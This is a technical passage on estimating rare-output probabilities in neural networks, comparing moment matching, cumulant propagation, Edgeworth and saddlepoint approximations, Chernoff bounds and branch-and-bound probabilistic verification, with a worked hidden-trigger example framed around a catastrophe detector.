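All of these formulas assume that the input to the activation function is Gaussian. If the network's inputs are jointly Gaussian, this is true in the first hidden layer, because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian. But the output of a ReLU is not Gaussian. If its input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its output is 0 half the time and never negative. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as that output would be negative about 25% of the time.

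Moment matching makes this replacement anyway, and the next layer's calculation starts from the Gaussian. Suppose a network applies a ReLU twice in a row. The second ReLU changes nothing, so the true mean stays at 0.399. Moment matching puts a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 into the formula for the second ReLU and gets 0.485, which is 21% too high.

The usual defence of the Gaussian approximation is the central limit theorem. A neuron in the next layer adds up many activations, and a sum of many weakly dependent contributions of similar size is close to Gaussian even if the individual contributions are not. Wright and colleagues call this a loose justification. It fails when a few contributions dominate the sum. In another of Kuang and Lin's examples, a hidden neuron outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean and variance are both 1. The next neuron outputs α if this value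 exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. The true output is always 0, but a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1 exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. With α = 1,000, moment matching estimates an average output of about 23.

The word "exact" in Kuang and Lin's title applies to the mean and covariance of one layer's output when its input is Gaussian. For deeper networks, they prove an error bound that becomes 16 times smaller when the inputs' standard deviation is halved, once the inputs are concentrated enough. For linearisation, which replaces each layer with its tangent at the mean, the improvement is typically only 4 times.

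The proof requires activation functions with four bounded derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. It also measures error by comparing the averages of smooth functions of the output. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 when the network fails isn't smooth, so the theorem doesn't bound the error in a failure probability.

### What cumulants measure

Keeping more information about the shape of each distribution should reduce the error from the Gaussian replacement. Cumulants are a convenient way to store it. The partition formula defines them from averages of products:

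E[X₁X₂⋯Xₖ] = the sum, over all ways of dividing X₁, …, Xₖ into groups, of the product of the groups' cumulants.

With one variable there is only one group, so the first-order cumulant κ(X₁) is the mean. Two variables can be together or apart:

E[X₁X₂] = κ(X₁, X₂) + κ(X₁)κ(X₂).

The second-order cumulant is therefore the covariance, or the variance if both variables are the same. Three variables can be divided in five ways:

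E[X₁X₂X₃] = κ(X₁, X₂, X₃) + κ(X₁, X₂)κ(X₃) + κ(X₁, X₃)κ(X₂) + κ(X₂, X₃)κ(X₁) + κ(X₁)κ(X₂)κ(X₃).

The third-order cumulant is what remains of the average product after subtracting everything that the means and covariances explain.

All cumulants of a Gaussian above the second order are zero. The output of a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input has a third cumulant of about 0.326 because it has a long right tail. Joint cumulants of independent variables are zero, so the cumulants of a sum of independent variables add. If we add n independent copies of the ReLU output and divide by √n, the variance stays at 0.341 but the third cumulant falls to 0.326/√n, or about 0.02 for 256 copies. By the central limit theorem, the scaled sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows, and the third cumulant gives a measure of how far it still is from one.

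Random weights make the higher cumulants even smaller, because contributions with opposite signs partly cancel. For random networks with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the cumulants of the neurons' inputs shrink with width as follows:

| Cumulant | Typical size at width n |
|---|---|
| Variance of one neuron | constant |
| Covariance of two different neurons | 1/√n |
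| Third order | 1/n |
| Fourth order, each neuron appearing an even number of times | 1/n |
| Fourth order, otherwise | 1/n^(3/2) |

In a wide random network, dropping the cumulants above some order should therefore do little harm.

### Cumulant propagation, step by step

Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits in 2022, and Wu and colleagues developed it for neural networks. The algorithm estimates the cumulants at every layer up to a maximum order K, which the user chooses, and mostly treats the rest as zero. This applies what Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. For standard Gaussian inputs, the algorithm starts with a variance of 1 for each input and sets every other cumulant to zero.

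At a weight matrix, cumulants follow a multilinear rule. For third-order cumulants, it is

κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₗ) = Σ Wᵢₐ Wⱼᵦ Wₗ꜀ κ(Xₐ, Xᵦ, X꜀),

where the sum runs over all choices of three neurons a, b and c in the previous layer. (The subscript β stands for b.) The rules Wμ and WΣWᵀ are the first- and second-order versions. This step introduces no new error, but it takes most of the computation. There are n^K cumulants of order K, and updating them takes on the order of n^(K+1) operations.

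At an activation function, the algorithm uses a generalisation of Wright and colleagues' series that also accepts inputs with non-zero higher cumulants. Each term multiplies Hermite coefficients by cumulants of the inputs. For three different neurons, the largest terms are

κ(h(Zᵢ), h(Zⱼ), h(Zₗ)) ≈ c₁(i)c₁(j)c₁(l) κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₗ) + c₁(i)c₂(j)c₁(l) Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) Cov(Zⱼ, Zₗ) + …,

plus two more like the second one, with i or l as the shared neuron. The first term passes on a third-order cumulant that was already there. The second creates a new one from two covariances, even if the inputs were exactly Gaussian. Both are typically of size 1/n, so an algorithm that tracks third-order cumulants needs both.

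The full series has infinitely many terms unless h is a polynomial, and the algorithm keeps only a subset that depends on K. Wu and colleagues expect any fixed cut-off to become accurate as the width grows, but they don't expect the infinite series to converge at a fixed width. Including more terms may therefore not make the estimate for a particular network more accurate.

After the last weight matrix, the algorithm returns the estimated mean of each output. With K = 2, the whole procedure is close to Wright and colleagues' covariance propagation.

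### Repeated neurons and power cumulants

Truncating the covariance series works well for different neurons but badly when the same neuron appears more than once. In a network of width n, each extra factor of Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) multiplies a term by about 1/√n if i and j are different neurons. If they are the same neuron, the covariance is a variance, which doesn't shrink with width, so the later terms stay important however wide the network is.

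For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. The next layer multiplies these variances by squared weights, which are never negative, and sums them, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The accumulated errors then distort the estimated means, because a ReLU's mean output depends on the variance of its input.

The remedy is to treat powers of the activation function as activation functions in their own right. A variance is E[h(Z)²] − E[h(Z)]², and both averages are one-dimensional Gaussian integrals. For the ReLU, the formulas at the start of this section give them directly. Wu and colleagues extend this to higher orders with *power cumulants*, which are cumulants of powers of different neurons' outputs. For example, writing hᵢ for h(Zᵢ),

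κ(hᵢ, hᵢ, hⱼ) = κ(hᵢ², hⱼ) − 2κ(hᵢ)κ(hᵢ, hⱼ).

Neuron i appears twice on the left, but no cumulant on the right contains the same neuron twice. The algorithm uses a separate Hermite expansion for hᵢ², whose coefficients include the terms that don't shrink, so it can safely truncate the series.

When K is odd, the algorithm needs another correction. The largest cumulants of order K + 1 are those in which the neurons appear in pairs, and they are too large to ignore. Storing them all would take a lot of memory, so the algorithm tracks only their total, which is the sum of the variances when K = 1. Wu and colleagues confirmed experimentally that without these two corrections, the error stops falling as the network gets wider.

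### The factorised version

With K = 3, a layer of 1,000 neurons has a billion third-order entries, counting every ordering of the same three neurons. The factorised version never writes them all out. It stores three matrices A, B and C, and recovers an entry when needed as

Σₛ Aᵢₛ Bⱼₛ Cₗₛ,

averaged over the orderings of i, j and l.

This is possible because the new third-order cumulants have a simple structure. In the term with Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) Cov(Zⱼ, Zₗ), both covariances involve neuron j, so n columns, one for each possible shared neuron, can represent all such terms.

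To apply a weight matrix, the algorithm computes WA, WB and WC. If the number of columns is proportional to n, this takes on the order of n³ operations instead of n⁴. Factorising changes only how the algorithm stores the numbers, so the final estimate is the same.

The disadvantage is that every activation function adds 6n columns. Total work for L hidden layers grows like L²n³, compared with Ln⁴ for the basic version. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the factorised version needs about a fifth as many operations as the basic version, based on the leading terms of Wu and colleagues' operation counts. In a sufficiently deep network of the same width, it would need more operations than the basic version.

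### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the average output of a random network. Both require the following conditions:

- The inputs are independent standard Gaussians.
- The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and every layer has width n.
- The number of hidden layers stays fixed as n grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials.
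- The tolerance ε is at most 1 and doesn't shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

According to Theorem 5.1, under these conditions there is an estimation procedure whose mean squared error over random choices of the weights is O(ε²) for each output, and whose running time is O(n²/ε²). Here O(·) means "at most a constant times", for large enough n. The basic algorithm achieves this running time, which matches that of sampling up to a constant factor.

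Theorem 5.2 adds the condition that ε² is at most of order 1/n². The factorised algorithm then needs O(n/ε²) operations, a factor of n fewer than sampling. For a width of 1,000 and a mean squared error of one in a million, the formulas give 10¹² operations for sampling and 10⁹ for cumulant propagation, ignoring the unknown constant factors.

The proof goes layer by layer. It shows that if the squared errors in the cumulants are of order 1/n^K at one layer, they are still of that order at the next. The random weights keep existing errors from growing by more than a constant factor, and the terms that the algorithm drops are small enough not to change the order. Leaving out constants and holding depth fixed, the costs and errors compare as follows:

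| Version | Operations | Mean squared error | Error of sampling with the same operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | n² | 1/n | 1 |
| K = 2 | n³ | 1/n² | 1/n |
| K = 3, basic | n⁴ | 1/n³ | 1/n² |
| K = 3, factorised | n³ | 1/n³ | 1/n |
| K = 4, factorised | n⁴ | 1/n⁴ | 1/n² |

Some rows look better than the theorems guarantee because K must be a whole number, while the theorems cover every tolerance in their range. For example, if the target for ε² is 1/n^2.1, K = 2 isn't accurate enough and the algorithm has to use K = 3.

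Neither theorem bounds the error for any individual network. Up to 1% of random networks could have a squared error at least 100 times the average. The theorems also leave the constants unspecified, so they don't give a numerical value for that average. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its own work, acknowledges that the result guarantees nothing at any particular width.

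Sampling is stronger in this respect, because its standard error formula holds for each individual network and the samples provide an estimate of the error. Cumulant propagation provides no such estimate, and its error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error of their algorithm, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. If the error grows at that rate, doubling the depth L with K = 3 would make it eight times as large.

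The theorems don't yet cover ReLU networks, although Wu and colleagues believe they can be extended. A proof would have to show that cutting off the infinite series causes little error and that small errors in a neuron's mean and variance have little effect on its Hermite coefficients. This is difficult for the ReLU because some of those coefficients can become arbitrarily large as the variance of the neuron's input approaches zero.

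A bigger gap is that the bound doesn't cover trained networks. It limits the average error over random weights, and the weights that training selects are such a small fraction of these that the error on them could be arbitrarily large. The reason for dropping the higher cumulants may also no longer apply. They are small in random networks because many unrelated contributions cancel, but training can align those contributions so that particular high-order cumulants become important. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the algorithm could still work if it were given "advice" about which of these cumulants to track, updated at each training step, but it has not yet developed a way to produce that advice.

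## A hidden trigger worked out by both methods

A dangerous behaviour may require many conditions to hold at once. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe detector (a classifier that marks a model's output as catastrophic or not) that flags an output only when it is too large in 20 particular directions. If each condition holds one time in a hundred, independently of the others, all 20 hold with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. The example is easier to work with if each condition holds half the time, because the true probability is then large enough to check every method against.

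Suppose a layer has 20 activations X₁, …, X₂₀, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The next layer computes their sum s, and a trigger neuron computes ReLU(s − 19). Changing an activation from +1 to −1 lowers s by 2, so s is 20 if all the activations are +1 and at most 18 otherwise. The trigger outputs 1 when s is 20 and 0 otherwise. Its average output is therefore the probability that it fires, which is 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

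### Intervals, samples and a Gaussian

Interval bound propagation starts with [−1, 1] for each activation. This gives [−20, 20] for s, [−39, 1] for s − 19 and [0, 1] for the trigger. The trigger's bound is as tight as possible, because the trigger outputs 1 when every activation is +1. But the bound would also be [0, 1] if the trigger fired on half of all inputs.

With 100,000 random samples, the trigger has about a 9% chance of firing at least once. Otherwise, the estimate is zero. If it fires once, the estimate is 10⁻⁵, more than ten times too high.

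Moment matching replaces s with a Gaussian that has the same mean, 0, and the same variance, 20. The threshold of 19 is then z = 19/√20 ≈ 4.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian exceeds it with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 11 times too high. The error arises because the Gaussian has too much probability this far from the mean. The position of the threshold doesn't cause it, since 19 is halfway between 18 and 20, the usual place to cut when a continuous distribution approximates a discrete one.

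### Why the fourth cumulant makes the probability negative

The fourth cumulant measures part of this difference in shape. For one activation it is E[X⁴] − 3E[X²]² = 1 − 3 = −2. Cumulants of independent variables add, so the fourth cumulant of s is −40. Dividing by the squared variance, 400, gives γ = −0.1 in standard units. The third cumulant is zero by symmetry.

The Edgeworth expansion is a standard way to correct a Gaussian using higher cumulants. Its first correction here is

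P(s > 19) ≈ 1 − Φ(z) + (γ/24)(z³ − 3z) p(z),

where Φ and p are the standard Gaussian's cumulative probability and density. The Gaussian part is 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ and the correction is −1.28 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimated probability is −2.0 × 10⁻⁶.

The correction has the right sign and reduces the absolute error from 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, but it is too large for a probability this small. Applying the same correction to the ReLU's average output gives −4.9 × 10⁻⁶, although a ReLU's output is never negative.

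This happens because the correction grows relative to the Gaussian tail farther from the mean. There, 1 − Φ(z) is roughly p(z)/z, so the ratio of the correction to the tail is roughly γz⁴/24. For n activations, γ is −2/n. The expansion is accurate in the sense that the correction shrinks as n grows at a fixed number of standard deviations. But the trigger fires about √n standard deviations from the mean, where the correction is about n/12 times as large as the Gaussian tail, so adding more activations makes the problem worse.

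Higher cumulants don't become negligible either. In standard units, the size of the cumulant of order 2r is proportional to n^(1−r), while z^(2r) grows like n^r, so their product is proportional to n for every r. The next group of Edgeworth terms, which includes the sixth cumulant, happens to bring the estimate to 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, which is 31% too high. The group after that moves it further away, to 1.44 × 10⁻⁶, so it would be hard to know where to stop without knowing the true answer.

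Statisticians have long known about this weakness. *Multivariate saddlepoint approximations in tail probability and conditional inference* (2010) notes that the Edgeworth expansion becomes less accurate in the far tail and can become negative. *Saddlepoint approximations for spatial panel data models* (2020) reports the same at a sample size of 24, with relative errors that sometimes exceeded 100%. The expansion controls the absolute error, but estimating a rare event's probability requires an error that is small relative to that probability.

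Cumulant propagation can have a similar problem. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) found that tracking only some of the correlations in an arithmetic circuit can produce a negative estimate for the average of a square. The procedure doesn't ensure that the stored numbers match any real distribution.

### Proved bounds from independence

For a proof, we can use the fact that e^(ts) is never negative and equals e^(20t) when the trigger fires. For any positive t, its average must therefore be at least e^(20t) times the firing probability. Rearranging gives

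P(s = 20) ≤ E[e^(ts)] / e^(20t) = (cosh t)²⁰ e^(−20t).

The equality holds because the factors are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. Each factor averages (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2, which is cosh t.

Hoeffding's inequality replaces cosh t with the larger but simpler e^(t²/2). The bound becomes e^(10t² − 20t), which is smallest at t = 1, where it equals e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. This is 48 times the true probability. The bound is loose because it uses only the facts that the 20 variables are independent, lie between −1 and 1, and have mean 0.

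The Chernoff bound keeps the exact function, so it can be written as

((1 + e^(−2t))/2)²⁰.

The proved bound is within about 5% of the true probability at t = 3 and approaches the exact value, 2⁻²⁰, as t grows. It becomes exact in the limit because the trigger fires only at the largest possible value of s. For a less extreme event, the Chernoff bound is usually somewhat loose.

The moment generating function, E[e^(ts)] as a function of t, contains every moment of s. The saddlepoint method uses it to make an estimate instead of a bound. The method multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to e^(ts), choosing t so that the average of s moves from 0 to 19. The threshold is then in the middle of the reweighted distribution, where a Gaussian fits much better. The version for quantities that move in steps gives 9.0 × 10⁻⁷, about 6% too low.

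*Extreme value theory for singular subspace estimation in the matrix denoising model* (2025) explains that the saddlepoint approximation, unlike the Edgeworth expansion, controls relative error even where the density is very small. But the approximation needs the whole generating function, which a method that stores only a few cumulants doesn't have. The function's simple form here also depends on the activations being independent.

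### Changing one activation

Now suppose the first nineteen activations are still independent, but the twentieth is their product:

X₂₀ = X₁X₂⋯X₁₉.

If the first nineteen are all +1, so is the twentieth. The trigger therefore fires with probability 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is twice the earlier probability. We call this version the doubled trigger.

If we put a minus sign in front of the product instead, the twentieth activation is −1 whenever the other nineteen are +1. Then s never exceeds 18 and the trigger never fires. We call this the dead trigger.

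An ordinary network can compute either version. The product is +1 if an even number of the nineteen activations are −1, and −1 otherwise. It therefore alternates between +1 and −1 as the number of −1s increases, and a layer of 19 ReLUs can reproduce this pattern exactly.

The original, doubled and dead triggers all have exactly the same moments up to order 19. To prove this, we take the average of any product of at most 19 activations, with repeats allowed. Each activation squared is 1, so pairs of the same activation cancel, leaving either 1 or a product of different activations, which we call S.

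- If nothing remains, the average is 1 in all three networks.
- If S doesn't include X₂₀, it is a product of independent activations with mean 0, so its average is 0.
- If S includes X₂₀, replace X₂₀ with plus or minus the product of the first nineteen. Every other activation in S now appears twice and cancels. This leaves plus or minus the product of those among the first nineteen that were not in S. There is at least one, because S contains at most 19 of the 20 activations, so the average is again 0.

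The original network also gives 0 in the last case, because all its activations are independent. This completes the proof that the moments agree up to order 19. Cumulants up to that order are calculated from these moments, so they agree too.

The first difference appears at order 20. The average of X₁X₂⋯X₂₀ is 0 in the original network, 1 with the doubled trigger and −1 with the dead one. The difference would be hard to see in the distribution of s itself, because the twentieth moment of s is about 1.3 × 10²¹ in the original network and changing the twentieth activation raises or lowers it by 20!, which is less than 0.2%.

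So no method that describes these activations only by their moments below order 20 can tell the doubled trigger, which fires with probability 2⁻¹⁹, from the dead one, which never fires. Those moments are the same in both cases, so the method must give the same estimate, which is wrong by at least 2⁻²⁰ in one of them. Any positive estimate is a false alarm for the dead trigger, and an estimate of zero misses the doubled one.

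Answering 2⁻²⁰, the probability if the activations were independent, gives the smallest possible worst-case error. This fits what Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as independent until there is a reason to think they are related, and then revising the estimate. Someone who noticed how the network computes X₂₀ would have such a reason.

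Intervals can't distinguish the two cases either. Given a range of [−1, 1] for every activation, they bound the trigger's output by [0, 1] in both networks. For the dead trigger, whose output is always 0, this is a false alarm caused by the dependency problem.

The Chernoff calculation does worse if we forget to check that the activations are independent. With the doubled trigger they no longer are, so the theorem doesn't apply. The calculation still gives 2⁻²⁰ as an upper bound, but the trigger fires twice that often.

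### How much low-order moments leave open

The gap between the doubled and dead triggers is small in absolute terms, but it can be much larger when fewer moments match. Variables that take only two values match the moments of independent variables up to order k exactly when they are *k-wise independent*, meaning every group of k variables is independent. Benjamini, Gurel-Gurevich and Peled (2012), in *On K-wise Independent Distributions and Boolean Functions*, asked how large k must be for a function of such variables to behave almost as if they were all independent. Our trigger is a logical AND, one of the functions they studied.

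Berend, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1*, give exact formulas for several values of k. For k = 4, a general upper limit appears in Peled, Yadin and Yehudayoff (2008), in *The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1*. For our 20 activations, the results are as follows:

| Moments match up to order | Lowest possible firing probability | Highest possible firing probability |
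|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 in 22 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 in 40 |
| 4 | 0 | no more than 1 in 211 |
| 19 | 0 | 1 in 524,288 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

The dead trigger accounts for all the zeros because its moments match up to order 19. The doubled trigger reaches the highest possible probability for order 19.

The distribution behind the first row sets all 20 activations to +1 with probability 1/22, a random ten of them to +1 with probability 11/22, and a random nine to +1 with probability 10/22. Every activation still has mean 0 and every pair still has covariance 0, so a Gaussian with matched moments gives the same 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ as before, but the trigger fires more than 4,000 times as often as that estimate.

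The possible error is far greater for the catastrophe detector with 20 conditions. Berend and colleagues prove that if every group of k conditions is independent and each condition has a small enough probability p, the highest possible probability of all the conditions holding is exactly pᵏ. With p = 1/100, that probability can be as high as one in 10,000 if every pair is independent, and one in a million if every group of three is. The estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ requires all 20 to be independent.

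These are worst cases, and a trained network need not resemble any of them. They also limit only methods that keep just the low-order moments of this layer. Sampling doesn't depend on moments, and the doubled trigger would have a 95% chance of firing at least once in about 1.6 million runs. Checking all 2¹⁹ combinations of the first nineteen activations would give exact answers in both cases, though this soon becomes impossible as the number of activations grows.

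Another way to tell them apart is to keep track of how earlier layers computed X₂₀. In these networks the relationship is clear from the weights, unlike in triggers deliberately hidden with cryptography, but a method that summarises each layer and then discards the previous one still loses it. The Alignment Research Center gives a similar example, in which one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and the next computes it again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but a method that no longer has a record of how the first was computed treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. The Center concludes that an estimator must model the activations of all layers together.

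## Proved bounds on probabilities

A proved bound on a probability is a pair of numbers with a proof that the true probability p lies between them. Like an estimate, it describes how often an event occurs, and it is also sound. The Chernoff bound on the hidden trigger was an example, but it required the activations of a hidden layer to be independent, which they rarely are. The methods in this section start with a distribution over the network's inputs instead.

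The test case is again the max network, y + ReLU(x − y), with x and y independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An output is bad if it is at least 0.5. The output is below 0.5 exactly when both inputs are, which has probability 0.25, so the probability p of a bad output is 0.75.

### Linear bounds and a distribution over the inputs

CROWN bounds a network's output above and below by linear functions of its inputs. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adds a distribution over those inputs. The output is at least 0.5 whenever the lower function is, so the probability that the lower function is at least 0.5 is a lower bound on p. The same probability for the upper function is an upper bound. If the inputs are Gaussian, both linear functions are Gaussian too, and a standard formula gives the two probabilities. For other independent inputs with fixed limits, Hoeffding's inequality can bound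 these probabilities.

For the max network, y is a valid lower function and ½(x + y + 1) is a valid upper function. The lower function is at least 0.5 with probability 0.5, and the upper function is always at least 0.5, so p lies between 0.5 and 1.

This approach can prove more than a worst-case analysis because random inputs rarely all change the output in the same direction. Suppose a linear lower function has the same coefficient a for each of 784 pixels, and each pixel varies independently by up to r around its central value. In the worst case, the function falls by 784ar. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it falls by more than about 120ar is at most 1 in 10,000. The practical gain is smaller, because the linear functions must still hold over the whole box and become looser as the box grows.

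In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) reimplemented PROVEN and tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits. In each case, PROVEN had to determine whether a classifier keeps the right label with a probability of at least 95% when small Gaussian noise is added to an image. It settled 70% of cases for a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, but only 7% for one with ten hidden layers of 1,024. It took at most 0.05 seconds per case on average. More computing time can't settle the remaining cases, because the method makes only one pass.

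### Adding up regions of the input space

Dividing the inputs into regions can tighten the bounds. If a sound method proves that every output from a region is bad, the region's probability counts towards the lower bound on the probability of a bad output. If it proves that none is bad, the region's probability is subtracted from the upper bound. Regions where it proves neither are undecided.

With the whole square as one region, IBP bounds the max network's output by [0, 2], which decides nothing. Cutting the square into smaller boxes of equal size gives the following:

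| Boxes | Proved bad | Proved safe | Undecided | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 16 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 64 | 44 | 12 | 8 | 0.6875 to 0.8125 |

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, concentrate the work where it matters most. Their algorithm repeatedly takes the undecided boxes with the largest probability, bounds the outputs with CROWN, and cuts a box in two if it remains undecided. The bounds are valid whenever the algorithm stops, and under mild conditions they converge to the true probability. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the implementation doesn't account for rounding.)

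They tested it on the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues had verified, which have five inputs. The task was to bound the share of inputs that break a safety property, under a uniform distribution. A separate exact tool supplied the true rates:

| | Network N4,3 | Network N4,9 | Network N5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
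| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

These bounds are useful for failures that happen on about one in a hundred inputs. Bounding one-in-a-million failures this way would be harder because of how the required computation grows.

### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

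In the max network, halving the side of the boxes halved the undecided probability but doubled the number of undecided boxes. These boxes lie along the boundary between good and bad inputs, which is a line when the network has two inputs. With d inputs the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so halving the side multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(d−1). This factor is 16 for five inputs, 256 for nine, and more than 10²³⁵ for the 784 pixels of a digit image.

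The collision-avoidance results roughly fit this rule. With five inputs, 60 times as much computation should narrow the bounds by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. Between one minute and one hour of computation, the bounds narrowed by a factor of 2.6 for N4,3 and N5,8, but by a factor of 7 for N4,9. If the rule continued to hold, narrowing the bounds for N4,3 to a width of one in a million would take around 10¹⁵ hours.

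Boetius and colleagues also built a benchmark from US census data to find their method's limits. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the verifier checks whether they give a favourable answer about equally often for men and women. The number of possible cases to check grows from two with one input to 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. For networks of ten neurons, the method took less than half an hour with seven inputs but reached the one-hour limit with eight. The number of neurons mattered much less. With four inputs, the time hardly changed between 10 neurons and 10,000, although the larger networks may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

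Better cuts reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to find roughly where the boundary lies, then cut along it. The samples only guide the cuts, and CROWN still has to prove each region safe or unsafe. On one collision-avoidance network, this gave bounds 0.015 apart in 47 seconds, while an earlier tool, ProbStar, left a gap of 0.063 after 316 seconds. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, which at the upper end leaves the probability almost unknown.

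### Why counting unsafe inputs is hard

Some of this cost is unavoidable. Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete used a network that adds up the satisfied clauses of a logical formula. One more ReLU can make the output 1 if all the clauses are satisfied and 0 otherwise. If each of the n inputs is 0 or 1 with equal probability, then

average output = (number of assignments that satisfy the formula) / 2ⁿ.

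Computing this average exactly therefore means counting the satisfying assignments. Counting problems of this kind make up the class #P, and a problem is #P-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for all of them. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, showed that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is both #P-hard and in #P. Computing the probability of a bad output under a general distribution is at least as hard.

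Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula can be hard even when finding one is easy. If every clause has only two literals, an efficient algorithm can find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, but counting them all is #P-complete.

Asking for bounds instead of an exact count doesn't necessarily make the problem tractable. An upper bound that is always within a factor of ten of the true probability must be zero when the formula has no satisfying assignment and positive when it has one, so computing it would solve the original NP-complete problem. Sampling avoids this difficulty because it controls only the absolute error, which is tiny when the estimate is zero and the true probability is 2⁻ⁿ.

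### Approximate distributions with a proved error

Moment matching does not bound its error. One way to bound the error is to track the Wasserstein distance, W, between each layer's true distribution and the simpler one that replaces it. W is the smallest root-mean-square gap between the two distributions' values over all ways of pairing them.

Two properties make it possible to propagate a bound on W through a network. A function that stretches distances by at most a factor L multiplies W by at most L. When a method makes a further approximation, the triangle inequality bounds the total distance by the sum of the individual distances.

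In the network that applies a ReLU twice, for example, the distance W between the true distribution and the matched Gaussian is 0.313 after the first ReLU. The second ReLU can't increase W, and the means of two distributions never differ by more than the W between them. Moment matching estimates the final mean as 0.485, so the true mean must lie between 0.172 and 0.798. The bound of 0.313 is nearly four times the actual error of 0.086.

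*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patane and colleagues, 2024) uses mixtures of Gaussians, which can fit a distribution much more closely. The networks have random weights and a fixed input. At each hidden layer, the method replaces the current distribution with a finite set of weighted points and applies the activation function to each point. The random weights of the next layer turn the points into a mixture of Gaussians, which the method then simplifies to limit the number of components. The paper's theorem bounds the error from every step and combines these bounds layer by layer into an upper bound on W at the output.

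This kind of bound can become loose in deep networks. A wide layer with random weights of variance 2/n stretches an error by a factor of at most about 2.8. If a proof uses this factor at every layer, its bound on an early error grows by a factor of about 33,000 over ten layers, even though most errors would grow far less.

A small W also says little about rare events. If the approximate output exceeds t − δ with probability q, the true output exceeds t with probability at most

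q + (W/δ)².

The second term bounds the chance that paired values differ by more than δ. With δ = 0.1, this term is below one in a million only if W is below 0.0001.

### Sets of distributions

All these bounds assume that the input distribution is correct. A probability box, or p-box, relaxes this assumption. It sets lower and upper bounds on the probability that a quantity is at most t, for every t, and represents every distribution within those bounds. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) computes such bounds for a network's output and checks Monte Carlo estimates against them.

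A p-box for each input doesn't specify how the inputs depend on one another. For the hidden trigger, if we know only that each of its 20 activations is +1 half the time, the firing probability can be anything from 0 to 1/2. It is 1/2 if all 20 are copies of the same coin flip, and 2⁻²⁰ if they are independent.

*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) presents a method that carries both kinds of uncertainty through a network. The method describes each neuron by a list of intervals, with lower and upper limits on the probability of each. It also keeps lower and upper limits on the copula, a function that describes how variables depend on one another, separately from their individual distributions. To add neurons, it takes every combination of their intervals, adds the endpoints, and uses the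 copula limits to bound the combination's probability. For example, if two neurons each lie in [0, 0.5] or [0.5, 1] with equal probability, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4 if the neurons are independent, and anything from 0 to 1/2 if nothing is known about their dependence.

A ReLU needs special treatment because it maps every negative value to zero. The method merges all intervals that reach zero or below into a single interval, which keeps the bounds sound but loosens them.

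The number of combinations is the main obstacle. If five neurons have ten intervals each, a neuron in the next layer has 10⁵ intervals, one for each combination. If that layer also has five neurons, a neuron in the layer after it has 10²⁵. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, and expect that a practical version may have to merge intervals during propagation.

### Compact proofs from understanding a network

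Another way to reduce the cost is to understand what the network does. The hidden trigger has at least three proofs:

- Running all 2²⁰ combinations of activations proves that it fires with probability exactly 2⁻²⁰, but takes about a million runs.
- Interval arithmetic takes a few operations and proves only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.
- Noticing that a single −1 keeps the sum at 18 or below proves the exact probability in a few lines.

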